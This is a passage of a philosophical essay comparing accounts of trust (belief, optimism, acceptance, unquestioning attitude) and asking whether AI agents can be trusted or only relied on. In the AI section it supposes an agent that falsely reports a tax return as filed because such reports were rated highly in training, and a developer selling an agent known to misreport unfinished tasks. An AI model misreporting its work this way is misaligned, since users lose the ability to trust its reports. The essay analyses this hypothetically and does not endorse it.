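Keren thinks the example doesn't clearly show trust without belief, because trust, trustworthiness and belief all come in degrees. Parents who expect their daughter to respond to their trust already believe that she has some goodwill, some idea of what is right and some concern about letting them down, so they believe she is trustworthy to a degree. Keren points out that Jones and Faulkner themselves define a trustworthy person as someone who is moved by others counting on her. Keren also asks whether parents with grave doubts really trust their daughter or only act as if they do.

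His reply works better for McGeer's parents than for parents who count on their daughter's wish for esteem. Pettit distinguishes believing that someone is trustworthy from believing that she will respond to a good opinion. A girl who behaves well only to win praise is responding to her parents' trust, but she isn't moved by their reliance on her. If they left her in charge and she never expected to hear what they thought of the result, she might not behave well.

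It is also unclear how much belief Keren requires. Parents who think their daughter has a one in three chance of responding may count as believing "to a degree" that she will. But then almost anyone who isn't certain of failure meets the requirement, and Holton has little reason to reject it, since it adds little to his own limit on trust. If Keren requires more, some parents who take a chance on a very difficult child won't meet the requirement, and he will have to say that they don't trust the child at all.

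Keren thinks other examples are a better test than the one about the teenager. In one, Anne seriously doubts her mother-in-law's goodwill and doubts that she will ever change. Anne would like to trust her because it would make her husband happy, and she can certainly act as if she does. But Keren thinks it is far from clear that Anne can really trust her without losing at least some of her doubts.

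His other example is a married couple, the Barneses. Mr Barnes is completely faithful, but his wife has always suspected him, and her suspicions nearly ended the marriage. After counselling, she behaves as a trusting wife would and even feels optimistic about him. Deep down, though, she thinks her optimism is unfounded and her doubts are justified. If Mr Barnes discovered this, he could complain that she didn't really trust him. She could not sensibly reply that she trusted him but had grave doubts about whether he was trustworthy.

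The example of the Barneses is a good objection to the view that optimistic feelings are enough for trust. But nobody in either example hopes to make someone more trustworthy. Anne thinks her mother-in-law will never change, and Mr Barnes doesn't need to. Someone who believes in therapeutic trust could agree with Keren about both examples.

Suppose instead that Mr Barnes had an affair some years ago, and that his wife has stopped checking his phone to give him a chance to prove himself. We would naturally say that she had decided to trust him despite her doubts. Hieronymi would treat this like the dinner with the man who had often failed to turn up, and say that it falls short of full trust. Mr Barnes may well be grateful, but he will probably also hope that one day his wife will no longer doubt him.

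## Trust as feeling, acceptance or not questioning

The student in the trust circle and the parents of the unreliable teenager ask themselves whether to trust someone, but most people who trust never do this. A woman who trusts her husband may feel at ease with him, plan her week around what he has said he will do, or never wonder whether he is honest. Several philosophers think that trust can be a state like one of these, rather than a belief or Holton's kind of reliance. Their accounts differ on whether people can enter the state at will, how it responds to evidence, and how it goes wrong.

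### Optimism about another person

In a 1996 paper, Karen Jones argued that trust is mainly a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. Suppose you have lent your neighbour garden tools. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones's view implies that you trust your neighbour to return them only if you are optimistic that she will, whether or not you also believe she will.

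Jones compares trust to emotions because emotions affect what people notice and how they interpret it. A woman frightened on a dark street may hear footsteps behind her as pursuit and miss the squeak of a pushchair. Optimism instead favours innocent interpretations. If your neighbour doesn't return the tools on Sunday, you will probably assume that she hasn't finished her hedge. It doesn't occur to you that she might mean to keep them.

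Feelings also persist when people believe they are unwarranted. A man whose first wife deceived him may be convinced that his second wife is honest and still feel uneasy whenever she works late. If trust is a feeling, that would explain why he can't trust her fully even though he has every reason to.

He can't make himself feel optimistic by deciding to, either. In 1996, Jones agreed with Baier that people cannot trust at will, although she seems to have changed her mind later, as Frost-Arnold notes in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust* (2012). Evidence alone normally determines whether a belief is rational, but on Jones's account it does not determine whether trust is, and she thought this was an advantage of the account.

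Optimism can look like wishful thinking, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. He lost his trust in her years ago, but he is hopeful about this loan. Someone who thinks trust requires belief can say that the lender doesn't trust her, because he doesn't believe she will pay. Jones could reply that the lender is hopeful only about the money. If he were optimistic about her goodwill and competence, it would be natural to say that he trusted her again, however foolishly.

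Keren's objection to Holton is more serious for Jones. People always believe a speaker when they take her word for something, but feelings can occur without the matching belief. Someone can be terrified of a spider in a sealed jar while knowing that it can't hurt him. If trust is a feeling that only tends to produce belief, people should sometimes be able to take a speaker's word without believing her, which is hard to imagine.

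Jones might answer that people only call it "taking someone's word" when the feeling has led to a belief. A man could then feel full of trust in his sister and still not believe her when she says she has seen a ghost. But this seems to be because he doubts that she is a good judge of ghosts, so he doesn't trust her on that subject. It would be puzzling if he did trust her about the ghost and still didn't believe her, and Jones's account doesn't explain why.

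The comparison with emotions also assumes that we know what beliefs are. In *Response to Nancy Daukas* (2012), Jones recalls that she once took belief to be "the easy side of the belief/emotion contrast", but became less sure that she understood it the more she thought about emotions. Her doubt seems reasonable, since someone who believes that a colleague is lazy will notice his long lunches and overlook his late nights, much as someone who disliked him would. If beliefs can steer attention too, trust's effect on attention is weaker evidence that trust is a feeling.

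Trust also has a social side that most feelings lack. *The Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful* points out that people feel pressure not to let down those who trust them. If someone is afraid of you, you have no reason to live up to their fear. Being exposed to someone's resentment may explain part of this pressure, but optimism alone does not.

### Faulkner's reason to believe

Paul Faulkner also thinks that trust involves optimism about other people, and he tries to explain how trust can give people a reason to believe what they hear. In *Testimony and Trust* (2020), he applies this idea to affective trust, the kind that is open to betrayal. He sets aside merely predictive trust, such as trusting that a colleague who always comes in early will be there to open the door.

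Faulkner uses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain what happens when people tell each other things. Suppose someone wants a man to know that a Mr Y has been too familiar with his wife. She could show him a photograph of the two together or draw him a picture. The photograph would inform him even if he found it lying in the street. The drawing is no evidence by itself, so he can learn from it only if he realises that she wants him to believe what it shows and treats her wish as a reason to believe it.

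The fact that someone wants us to believe something is not normally a reason to believe it. Richard Moran thinks it becomes one when a speaker gives the listener her assurance, by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. But liars give assurances too, so the listener needs some reason to think that this one is genuine.

If trust includes the belief that the speaker is trustworthy, that belief could be the listener's reason for believing what she says. Faulkner asks where he got it. If he got it from her record, he is treating her words as evidence, like the reading on a thermometer. If he got it from the assurance itself, it gives him no reason to believe her, because a liar would have said the same thing.

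Faulkner's alternative is that David presumes his dependence on Susan will lead her to tell him the truth. Faulkner traces this presumption to David's good opinion of her, and ultimately to a generally optimistic outlook, which the philosopher Knud Løgstrup called a "zest for life". The presumption makes it reasonable for David to treat Susan's assurance as genuine. If she is lying, his belief is still reasonable, but it isn't justified. Faulkner compares this to a hallucination, which can make it reasonable for someone to believe something is there when nothing is.

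It is unclear whether an optimistic outlook can do this much. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist hear the same stranger say that the bridge is closed. On Faulkner's account, the optimist has a reason to believe her that the pessimist lacks, although they know the same things about her. The comparison with hallucination doesn't help much. It is reasonable to believe one's eyes partly because they are usually right, but whether an optimist's presumptions are usually right depends on whom he meets.

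Faulkner thinks that the presumption also explains how someone can trust an accused friend when the evidence points to her guilt. He notes that films often tell such stories, and argues that if trust required belief, the evidence would make this kind of trust impossible. But the loyal friend in such a film usually believes that the accused is innocent. He has often known her for years, which gives him evidence the police don't have. If he has no such evidence, the film may only show that people sometimes believe things they shouldn't.

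Faulkner gives the will a larger role than Jones did in 1996. People may rely on someone because they have no better option, but Faulkner holds that trust is always voluntary. After a friend has let them down, they can choose to give her the benefit of the doubt and put aside the suspicions that come to mind. They probably can't choose their outlook, though, which makes this easy for some people and nearly impossible for others.

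Affective trust can go wrong even when the listener ends up with a true belief. Suppose David finds out that Susan only guessed that the shop had closed, and happened to be right. Faulkner thinks he would still feel let down, because he trusted her to know what she was talking about.

### Trust as something to plan on

Frost-Arnold thinks trust can involve different states of mind. On her account, trusting someone to do something means either believing or accepting that they will do it, and planning on that basis. She takes her idea of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his sense, the treasurer who budgets without the council's grant accepts that the council will refuse it, although she doesn't believe that it will.

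People can accept things for practical reasons, so acceptance would explain how parents can trust a teenager for her own good. Frost-Arnold describes two other kinds of practical reason that philosophers had neglected. The first leads to what she calls "coping trust". In her example, a patient who needs a minor procedure hardly knows her doctor and has read that nobody supervises local doctors properly. Spending weeks investigating him would only make her anxious, so she decides to trust him and get on with planning her recovery.

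Frost-Arnold describes "corrective trust" as a response to one's own prejudice. Her example comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Herbert Greenleaf is looking for his missing son, Dickie. Dickie's girlfriend, Marge, rightly suspects Ripley, but Greenleaf dismisses her suspicions as "female intuition". Suppose he begins to see that he is prejudiced. If he knew how far this had distorted his judgement, he could follow the evidence by correcting for it, as a cook adds 50 grams when a scale reads 50 grams too low. But someone who has only just noticed a prejudice may have no idea how large it is. Frost-Arnold thinks that Greenleaf could still accept that Marge is right, because he doesn't want to wrong her, and use that to work out what to ask Ripley.

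This would be a decent thing to do, but it may not be trust. A detective can likewise assume for an afternoon that an anonymous tip is true, and plan his questions around it, without trusting whoever sent it. Frost-Arnold could accept this comparison, because she says she uses "trust" in a loose sense that also covers reliance. But then she has explained what trust and reliance have in common, and something else must distinguish them.

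Acceptance is voluntary, but only within limits. Frost-Arnold explains why by contrasting it with supposing. A cat owner can suppose that she has developed a severe allergy and work out that she would have to give up her cat. She doesn't then phone the animal shelter, as she would have reason to do if she accepted that she was allergic. Because people act on what they accept, they cannot reasonably accept something when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Frost-Arnold says that she could not trust a known con artist with her savings, however much she wanted to.

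Where the evidence is less clear, it matters how much harm a mistake would do. A woman might trust a friend with a secret that would be slightly embarrassing if it got out, but not with the same secret when it could ruin her. Frost-Arnold points out that she may believe both times that her friend will keep the secret, but set this belief aside when she has too much to lose.

Judith Baker objected to views of this kind, arguing that an accused friend wants people to believe her, not to pretend to. Frost-Arnold replies that acceptance is not pretence. Someone who accepts that her friend is innocent invites her to dinner as usual. Someone pretending has more to think about, such as how to seem relaxed and what to do if the accusation comes up.

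She is probably right about pretence, but Keren points out that this doesn't answer the objection. Because acceptance varies with the context, the host could accept her friend's innocence when she writes the guest list and tell her sister the next day that she has no idea whether the friend did it. She would not be pretending on either occasion, yet the friend would hardly feel that the host had taken her word for it.

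The objection is weaker when nobody is asked to believe anything. Frost-Arnold thinks that the man in Hieronymi's restaurant example might apologize for giving his companion cause to doubt him and thank her for trusting him anyway, as people do. When trust of this kind goes wrong, the truster has planned around something false. If she never believed it, she may have lost an evening without having to change her mind about the person she trusted.

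### Not asking the question

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen recalls a car crash in which an oncoming driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought as well of the average driver as before and relied on other drivers just as much. But he could no longer drive without worrying about what they might do, which made him realise how much he had trusted them.

If his beliefs and his reliance were the same as before, the trust he lost must have been something else. Nguyen thinks it was a settled habit of not asking whether other drivers would do what they should. Jones could say it was a feeling of optimism, and we can't tell from the crash which of them is right. But a person can have one without the other. Someone who cheerfully inspects climbing ropes for a living may feel no anxiety about them, yet she isn't taking them for granted while she inspects them. And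 most people walk on pavement without asking whether it will hold them, but feel nothing in particular about it.

Nguyen defines trusting someone or something to do a thing as having "an attitude of not questioning" that they will do it. He adapts this idea from Holton's work on willpower. When someone decides where to have dinner, she usually stops thinking about it. She won't reconsider just because she now slightly prefers noodles, but she will if the restaurant catches fire. Holton thinks a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. On Nguyen's account, trust has two similar layers. A person who trusts is disposed to accept straight away that the other will do what they are trusted to do, and to turn aside questions about whether to accept this.

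Such a person hasn't started weighing the evidence, so she isn't giving some of it too little weight. Keren's truster also leaves evidence unweighed, but he does so for a reason, which Nguyen's truster needn't have. Nguyen's toddler, for example, eats whatever his father hands him and presumably has no view about his father's commitments or goodwill.

Someone can have this attitude and still ask some questions. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and admits that hers is unreliable too. She still trusts her memory if she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her appointment. One mistake needn't end trust either. If a friend who knows a lot about films gets the cast of one wrong, you may check that film and still believe him about the rest.

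#### Why people need it

Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they can pay attention to so little at once. Someone doing a long calculation has to use a result from the first page on the tenth. She can't keep all her reasons for it in mind, so she relies on her memory of the result. If she rechecked it every time she used it, she would never finish.

We can rely on other people in the same way we rely on our own memory. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list. In the shop, he buys what is on it without trying to recall which items he added himself or questioning whether she was right to add milk. If she shouts that their child has got hold of a knife, he believes her as immediately as if he had seen it himself, and runs.

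Nguyen also extends this kind of trust to things, including phones and search engines. Someone who trusts the ground walks on it while thinking about something else. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she looks before every step. She still relies on the ground there, since she has nowhere else to put her feet, but she doesn't trust it. He thinks an experienced climber trusts her rope when she has stopped thinking about it and can give all her attention to the climb.

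#### Why it is hard to switch on or off

A beginning climber may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, and have every reason to think that the person holding the other end is careful, but still worry halfway up the wall. Nguyen describes a method that the climbing instructor Arno Ilgner uses. The beginner climbs slightly above his last anchor point and jumps off, repeatedly, until it bores him. Then he climbs a little higher and does the same. He had good evidence that the rope would hold before he started, but he has to get used to relying on it.

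Nguyen allows that someone can decide to trust a rope. She decides to stop questioning it, but she may still question it after that, and trying hard not to think about something can keep it in mind. So the decision may be only the beginning of coming to trust the rope. Nguyen says the same about Holton's trust circle, where the students do the exercise because they don't yet trust each other.

The habit can be just as hard to drop. Someone who learns that the third stair is loose may still step on it the next morning, because she hasn't thought about the stairs for years. A shock can break the habit at once, as the crash did, but a person can't restore it by reminding herself that such shocks are rare. Nguyen quotes the writer Betty Berzon, who needed weeks to recover her balance after an earthquake, even though her house hadn't fallen down.

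#### Feeling betrayed by the ground

Berzon also wrote that being "betrayed by the ground underneath you" feels like "the ultimate treachery". Baier would presumably say that she was speaking loosely, because the ground never owed her anything. Nguyen agrees that objects don't deserve moral blame, but he thinks people can be betrayed by things they have made part of how they think and act. People may feel betrayed by their own hands or memory in the same way, when these stop working as part of them, even though no promise has been broken.

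This would explain why people react differently to different failures. Nguyen says he is only annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but he reacts much more sharply when his computer mouse starts moving the pointer at random, because he uses the mouse almost as he uses his hand. Farmers depend on the weather, but they feel disappointed by bad weather rather than betrayed, because they never treated the weather as part of themselves. Nguyen thinks the same is true of people. You may be furious with an official who mishandles your visa, but it would be odd to say that he had betrayed you, because you were never close.

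These examples support the claim that people react more strongly to the failure of something they had stopped thinking about and were using almost as part of themselves. It is less clear that they show betrayal. Someone who learns that a friend lied to her may want an apology, and may later forgive him, but nobody wants an apology from a rope. Nguyen could reply that nobody wants one from their own memory either, yet people naturally say that it has betrayed them. He thinks there are at least two kinds of betrayal and doesn't claim they are the same in every way.

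Nguyen's definition may also seem to cover too much. A commuter who has stopped questioning that her train will be ten minutes late, and who leaves home ten minutes late every day, doesn't trust it to be late except as a joke. He says that we nearly always trust a thing only to perform particular functions, and being late isn't one of a train's functions. That seems a good answer about trains, but it is harder to apply to Kant. His neighbours may have set their clocks by him without questioning it, though telling them the time wasn't his function.

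The unquestioning attitude is dangerous when people adopt it too readily. Someone who stops questioning a source also stops catching its mistakes, and anyone who trusts her in the same way will repeat them. People also rarely know how far their dependence extends. Nguyen notes that a patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers whose work the doctor has read, and on the statisticians whose methods those researchers used. He thinks people can't avoid this danger by choosing a safer version of the attitude, because the attitude saves them effort by removing checks.

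### One word for several states

Nguyen offers his account as an addition to the others. He thinks that "trust" names several states, and that people often have more than one at once. Most drivers trust others on the road partly because they expect them to take care, and partly because they have stopped thinking about it.

If this pluralist view is right, the trust circle is less of a puzzle, because philosophers need not decide which attitude is real trust. A student who lets herself fall for the good of the class accepts that the others will catch her, while another student may believe it. A circus acrobat who has worked with the same partner for ten years may not think about whether the partner will catch her.

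Pluralism can make an account of trust too easy to defend, however, because its defender could dismiss any counterexample as a different kind of trust. A pluralist needs evidence that the states are distinct, and the best evidence is that people can have one without another. Nguyen kept his opinion of other drivers but lost his ease with them. Mrs Barnes feels optimistic about her husband without believing that he is faithful. A shopkeeper can plan on his new employee's honesty while feeling gloomy about him.

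These cases show that the states differ, but not that each should be called "trust", which would require them to have something in common. Nguyen reports Thomas Simpson's view that all talk of trust goes back to people's need to rely on one another to cooperate. On this view, people normally take that reliance for granted and talk about trust only when something threatens it. Because the threats vary, the word has come to stand for different things. A wife who suspects an affair and a client who suspects that a surveyor is incompetent both say that they have lost trust, but they are worried about different failings.

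Nguyen suggests that the states share something more basic than cooperation, since people also trust ropes. He starts from a world that Jones imagined, in which everyone is moral, rational and easy to read, but nobody acts because someone else is depending on them. People there could predict each other perfectly and would be quite safe, but they could not directly enlist each other's help with their own projects. Jones concludes that trust extends what a person can do. Nguyen thinks that not questioning a rope or a shopping list also does this, by letting people use things outside themselves almost as they use their own hands and memories.

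J. Adam Carter has proposed a different way of uniting them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an attitude counts as trust because of its standard for success. Trust succeeds if the trustee does what the truster entrusted to her, just as an archer's shot succeeds if it hits the target. Carter therefore doesn't have to say whether trust involves belief.

Jones has argued that there may also be a more basic kind of trust than trusting a particular person to do a particular thing. She calls it "basal trust" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks terror often undermines it. People who have lived through a bombing may no longer feel at ease in crowded places, even if they don't suspect anyone in the crowd.

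Even if there are several kinds of trust, some disputes remain. One is whether you could reasonably believe the accused friend for the sake of the friendship, which is still a question about belief.

The following table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Can people take it up at will? | How does it respond to evidence? | How does it go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of what someone will do (Gambetta) | No | It should follow all the evidence | The estimate is too high or too low |
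| Trusting belief (Hieronymi) | No, though people can entrust at will | It needs reasons that bear on what the person will do | The person betrays someone who really believed in her |
| Belief plus a reason not to take precautions (Keren) | No | The belief needs support, but the truster sets some evidence aside | The belief has no good basis, or the truster ignores too much |
| Reliance from the participant stance (Holton) | Yes, unless one believes that the person will fail | It needs no supporting evidence | The person lets down someone who may have had doubts from the start |
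| Optimism (Jones in 1996) | No | It affects which evidence people notice and how they read it | The truster overlooks the true explanation |
| Affective trust (Faulkner) | Partly, by giving the benefit of the doubt | It can survive some contrary evidence | The speaker lies, or is right only by luck |
| Belief or acceptance (Frost-Arnold) | Acceptance yes, belief no | Overwhelming contrary evidence rules out acceptance | Plans fail, or a friend finds that nobody believed her |
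| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | People can decide to stop questioning, but may need practice to do it | Only strong contrary evidence reopens the question | Mistakes pass unchecked from one person to the next |

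## Whether AI systems can be trusted or only relied on

Most accounts of trust assume that the trustee is a person. But people now hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate other software and work through a task in many steps. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to file her tax return by Friday. She gets the reply "I'll have it filed by Friday", and on Friday a message confirms that the return was filed. She relied on the agent, because she planned her week around this, but many philosophers think she could not properly have trusted it.

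### The reliance-only argument

Their argument runs as follows.

1. To trust someone is to rely on them while also seeing them as having some further feature, such as goodwill towards you or a commitment to do the thing.
2. AI systems have no such feature.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds the first premise in most of the leading philosophical accounts. Philosophers who accept it have to explain why people readily say that they don't trust their vacuum robot to clean the flat. According to Viehoff, they can say that these speakers are using a metaphor, like a lecturer who complains that his laptop loves to crash while he is teaching, or that they really believe the machine has abilities it lacks.

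The word "properly" matters, because most of these accounts concern how the truster sees the trustee. A man may tell his troubles to a voice on a helpline without realising that it is a program. If he thinks the voice cares about him, he seems to trust it. So the argument shows at most that trust in AI rests on a mistake, not that nobody trusts AI.

Mark Ryan gave an early statement of the argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Durán and Pozzi explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) that he tests AI against three accounts of trust. On an affective account, the trustee must have the truster's interests at heart. On a normative account, she must be obliged to do what she is trusted to do and deserve blame if she doesn't. Ryan thinks AI systems fail both tests. They can satisfy a rational-choice account, on which the truster only estimates how likely the trustee is to perform, but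 Ryan says this is just reliance. He concludes that people should either replace the expression "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or stop using it.

Ryan seems right that an estimate is not enough for the kind of trust that can be betrayed. Faulkner would still call such an estimate predictive trust, and nobody denies that people can have that in a machine.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, made the complaint more bluntly in a 2019 newspaper article attacking the guidelines. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite the article for the charge that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, quote his claim that "only humans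 can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". They also list the guidelines' requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. One could require all of these without using the word "trust", so changing the guidelines' title could be enough to meet Metzinger's objection.

Whether the second premise is true depends on which feature trust requires. Current AI agents are closer to having some of the proposed features than to having others.

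### Goodwill

Baier thinks that when we trust someone, we depend on their goodwill. An AI agent's messages are often warm, and developers train agents to be helpful, so the café owner's agent will usually behave as a well-meaning assistant would. But its warm words are poor evidence of goodwill, because a model that has learned from human writing would produce them whether or not it cared about the owner.

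The agent's actions could be better evidence. Suppose it told her that a free government website would do everything she is paying its developer for, although nobody had trained or instructed it to say so. Suppose also that researchers examined the model and found that its choice depended on how she would fare, not on how she would rate the answer. This would be a reason to take the idea of goodwill seriously. Some philosophers would still say that goodwill requires feelings, and there is no agreed test for feelings in a machine.

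The agent's lack of goodwill may not settle whether it can be trusted. Nguyen mentions the philosopher Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor for her professionalism and expects no goodwill. Many philosophers have since looked for another basis for trust. Jones, for example, suggests that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to come through.

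This would be easier to test. Researchers could give an agent the same task several hundred times, telling it in half the cases that the user is depending on the result. If the agent checked its work more thoroughly in those cases, it would be responding to trust, at least in its behaviour. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, thinks that engineers could aim for this by designing training rewards so that a system proves reliable when people trust it. But the café owner would presumably prefer an agent that was just as careful when nobody was counting on it. A friend's special effort for us is admirable because she has other things to do, whereas the same pattern in a program might only show that its work is careless the rest of the time.

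### Commitment

For Hawley, to trust someone is to take them to have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. A current AI agent comes closest to satisfying this account. When asked to file a tax return, it may write "I'll have it filed by Friday", as a bookkeeper would if she were taking on the job. It may also keep the task in its notes for days and send a warning if the tax office's website is down.

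But words don't always commit whatever produces them. When a recorded voice promises that someone will call back within a day, the promise commits the firm, not the recording. Someone at the firm wrote that message, whereas nobody at the AI company wrote or approved the one about the tax return. One could still say that the message about the tax return commits the company, which put the agent in a position to make promises to customers, just as a shop usually has to stand by what its sales staff tell people.

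Researchers could test whether the agent itself has a commitment by checking whether accepting a task changes what it does. A person who has promised something treats the promise as a reason to do it, even when something more attractive comes up. The test could adapt Hawley's pair of lunch cases. In some runs the café owner would only mention that she hopes to get her return in by Friday, and in others she would ask the agent to file it and the agent would accept. Then another user would offer the agent a different job. If its acceptance made no difference to what it did next, "I'll have it filed" was just a polite phrase. If the agent kept to the job, warned her as soon as it expected to miss the deadline, and reported its failures before she asked, it would be behaving like someone with a commitment.

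It would still be unclear who had the commitment. A bookkeeper who promises something on Monday has to answer for it on Friday. If an AI model makes the promise, the developer may have replaced it by Friday, and the new model may be working from the old one's notes. This doesn't rule out a commitment, because a firm can change its staff and keep its commitments. Viehoff notes that the philosopher Miranda Fricker allows institutions to have commitments. But a firm also has records, money and managers who can answer for it.

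### Obligation

Philip Nickel proposed in 2007 that trusting someone involves thinking that they have an obligation and will fulfil it. Joshua Hatherley, who applies a similar idea to medical AI, says that people rely on someone when they predict what she will do, and trust her when they judge that she ought to do it.

The agent ought to file the return only in the sense that brakes ought to work. This "ought" concerns what a thing is for, and nobody thinks that faulty brakes have done wrong. A bookkeeper has an obligation to her client, who can demand an explanation, blame her and claim compensation if she fails to meet it.

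An agent can satisfy the first demand to some extent. If the café owner asks why her return is missing, the agent will give an explanation and probably an apology. The apology means less if the agent would apologise just as readily for a mistake it hadn't made. An agent that accepted only fair complaints, and then handled the next client's return better without any retraining, would have something like the ability to take criticism.

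It is harder to see how anyone could penalise the agent. In the trust game, a common experiment, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A fine would have the same problem. Developers can retrain an agent after a failure, which may prevent another, but this is more like replacing a brake cable than punishing a driver. A law that let AI systems own property could get the café owner her money back, but it would not show that the agent understood that it owed her anything.

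The person who trusts has obligations too. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on sociology to argue that each party to a trusting relationship can make claims on the other. The person who trusts, for example, should not keep interfering and checking. Wacquez and colleagues think it would be absurd for someone to tell a robot to treat her as she deserves. It would be just as strange for the robot to make a claim on her. Keren's employee can complain about the camera over the till, but as far as anyone knows, the café owner does the agent no wrong if she watches everything it does.

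### Resentment

Holton argues that to trust someone is to rely on them from the participant stance, ready to feel betrayed. Because this depends on the truster's attitude, some users already seem to trust AI in this sense. Wacquez and colleagues report that when robots break people's expectations, people often react much as they would to a person, even though the robots have no intentions. They add that many of these studies used scripted scenarios, often in online videos, which may not show how people react to a robot they use every day.

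Such feelings may not be fitting, however. Strawson thought that resentment responds to the attitude someone has shown towards you, and a machine may have shown none. Chen admits that vulnerability is not enough, since people are extremely vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. Wacquez and colleagues hold that a robot can disappoint but cannot betray, because betrayal involves pursuing one's own interest and intending harm. That definition seems too strict. A friend who forgets to post a letter wishes you no harm, but he has betrayed you in Hieronymi's mild sense and shown that he didn't care quite enough.

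Suppose the agent wrongly told the café owner that her tax return had been filed. If it misread the tax office's confirmation page, resenting it seems as misplaced as resenting a faulty printer. But if researchers found that the model had registered the return as unfiled, and had reported success because such reports received higher ratings in training, the message would look much more like a lie. According to Durán and Pozzi, Lewis and Marsh connect a system's ability to betray people with its ability to deceive them, and think that people who reserve agency for humans unfairly favour their own species.

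A false report of this kind would give the strongest grounds for resenting an AI agent. Viehoff mentions the view that only a conscious being can deserve resentment, and someone who holds it will also want evidence that the agent is conscious. Users can already meet the conditions of Holton's account, but whether they should may therefore remain unclear for a long time.

### Does a little agency help?

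Some defenders of trust in AI reply that the systems have some agency. Starke and colleagues use Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which people can't take out of the lock until they have locked the door. The key plays a part in getting people to lock up, so perhaps it is an agent in a minimal sense. If a key can be an agent, an AI system surely can. But an agent in this sense need not have any of the disputed features, such as goodwill, which nobody expects from a key.

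Chen argues that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning that their states are about things in the world because people designed and use them for a purpose. A chess program's moves are aimed at checkmate because its programmers wanted it to win. But a shopping list is about milk for the same sort of reason and has no commitment to buy any, so derived intentionality isn't enough for commitment. Chen also expects people to feel betrayed by AI more often as they build it further into their plans. He may well be right, but a prediction about how users will feel doesn't show that AI systems can be trusted.

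### Trust without an agent

Other philosophers reject the first premise. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen thinks, the café owner trusts her agent once she stops asking whether it will file the return. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call a similar attitude "simple trust". Someone has simple trust in a system if she relies on it and plans to continue without gathering more information about how well it works. A doctor who has watched a system recommend good treatments for months, and no longer checks it, has simple trust in it.

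Durán and Pozzi doubt that this goes beyond reliance. People who take the lift to work every morning rely on it, and hardly any of them monitor it. Nguyen could answer that relying on a lift without a thought differs from relying on it nervously, which seems true. But philosophers who say that people merely rely on lifts can accept this and say that there are two ways of relying.

In 2022, Nickel offered an account that keeps some of the moral content of trust. He thinks people trust an AI system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to do what it is for. A hospital might let a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctors expect the system to work as it should, but if it doesn't, they blame its designers. Viehoff objects that if you feel betrayed by the engineer, you trusted the engineer rather than the system.

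Viehoff suggests that philosophers ask instead which concept of trust would be most useful. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because it fitted their best theories of how planets form. Viehoff wants the concept to separate trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. He argues that a concept restricted to agents and a broader one can both meet these criteria. The restricted concept picks out those whom people can motivate by trusting them, as the café owner might motivate a human bookkeeper. The broader one is also useful because it picks out what people have stopped checking.

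Viehoff is least convincing on feelings. He thinks the essential part of betrayal is the surprise of a sudden reversal, which a violinist can also feel when her bow fails during a concert. But Jones's parents could feel let down by the party even if they half expected it. Still, Viehoff seems right that either concept of trust is acceptable as long as everyone knows which one they are using. The café owner may have stopped questioning her agent, and the agent may also be unable to wrong her. Beyond those two facts, there is no further fact about whether she "really" trusts it.

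### The people behind the system

One can also accept the first premise and look for people behind the AI system to trust. Margit Sutrop argues that people who speak of trusting AI really trust the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. For Caltagirone and colleagues, the object of trust is the whole network around a system, including those who build it and those who produce the information it uses. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as trust in human relationships that AI mediates. On their view, designers are themselves dishonest when they encourage users to become attached to a system in ways that deceive them.

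This works well when a failure results from somebody's decision. If the developer knew that the agent often reported unfinished tasks as finished, and sold it anyway, the café owner can resent the company as she would a negligent builder.

Treating trust in an AI system as trust in its developers works less well when they cannot predict what the system will do. Durán and Pozzi point out that engineers may be unable to foresee how a system that learns and adapts will fail, for example by misdiagnosing a patient. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand their inner workings. He also thinks that trusting a thing differs from trusting its makers, even when they understand it perfectly. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to it, however honest the manufacturer was. An AI agent can also have a history that matters,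 since it may have saved a wrong figure in its notes last spring and used it ever since.

Developers can still deserve trust when their systems are unpredictable. A man can't predict everything his dog will do, but his neighbours can trust him to keep it on a lead and to own up if it bites someone. In the same way, the café owner can trust the company to test its agent and tell customers about known faults. But she isn't trusting its staff to file her return, since none of them has heard of it. She is relying on the agent for that. If the staff took every reasonable precaution and the return still went missing, perhaps nobody betrayed her.

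### "I trust the AI" and "I trust the moon"

Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can be a party to trust from whether people treat it as one. They describe a preprint in which participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" do not. Everett and colleagues take this to suggest that people see AI as something that can have good intentions.

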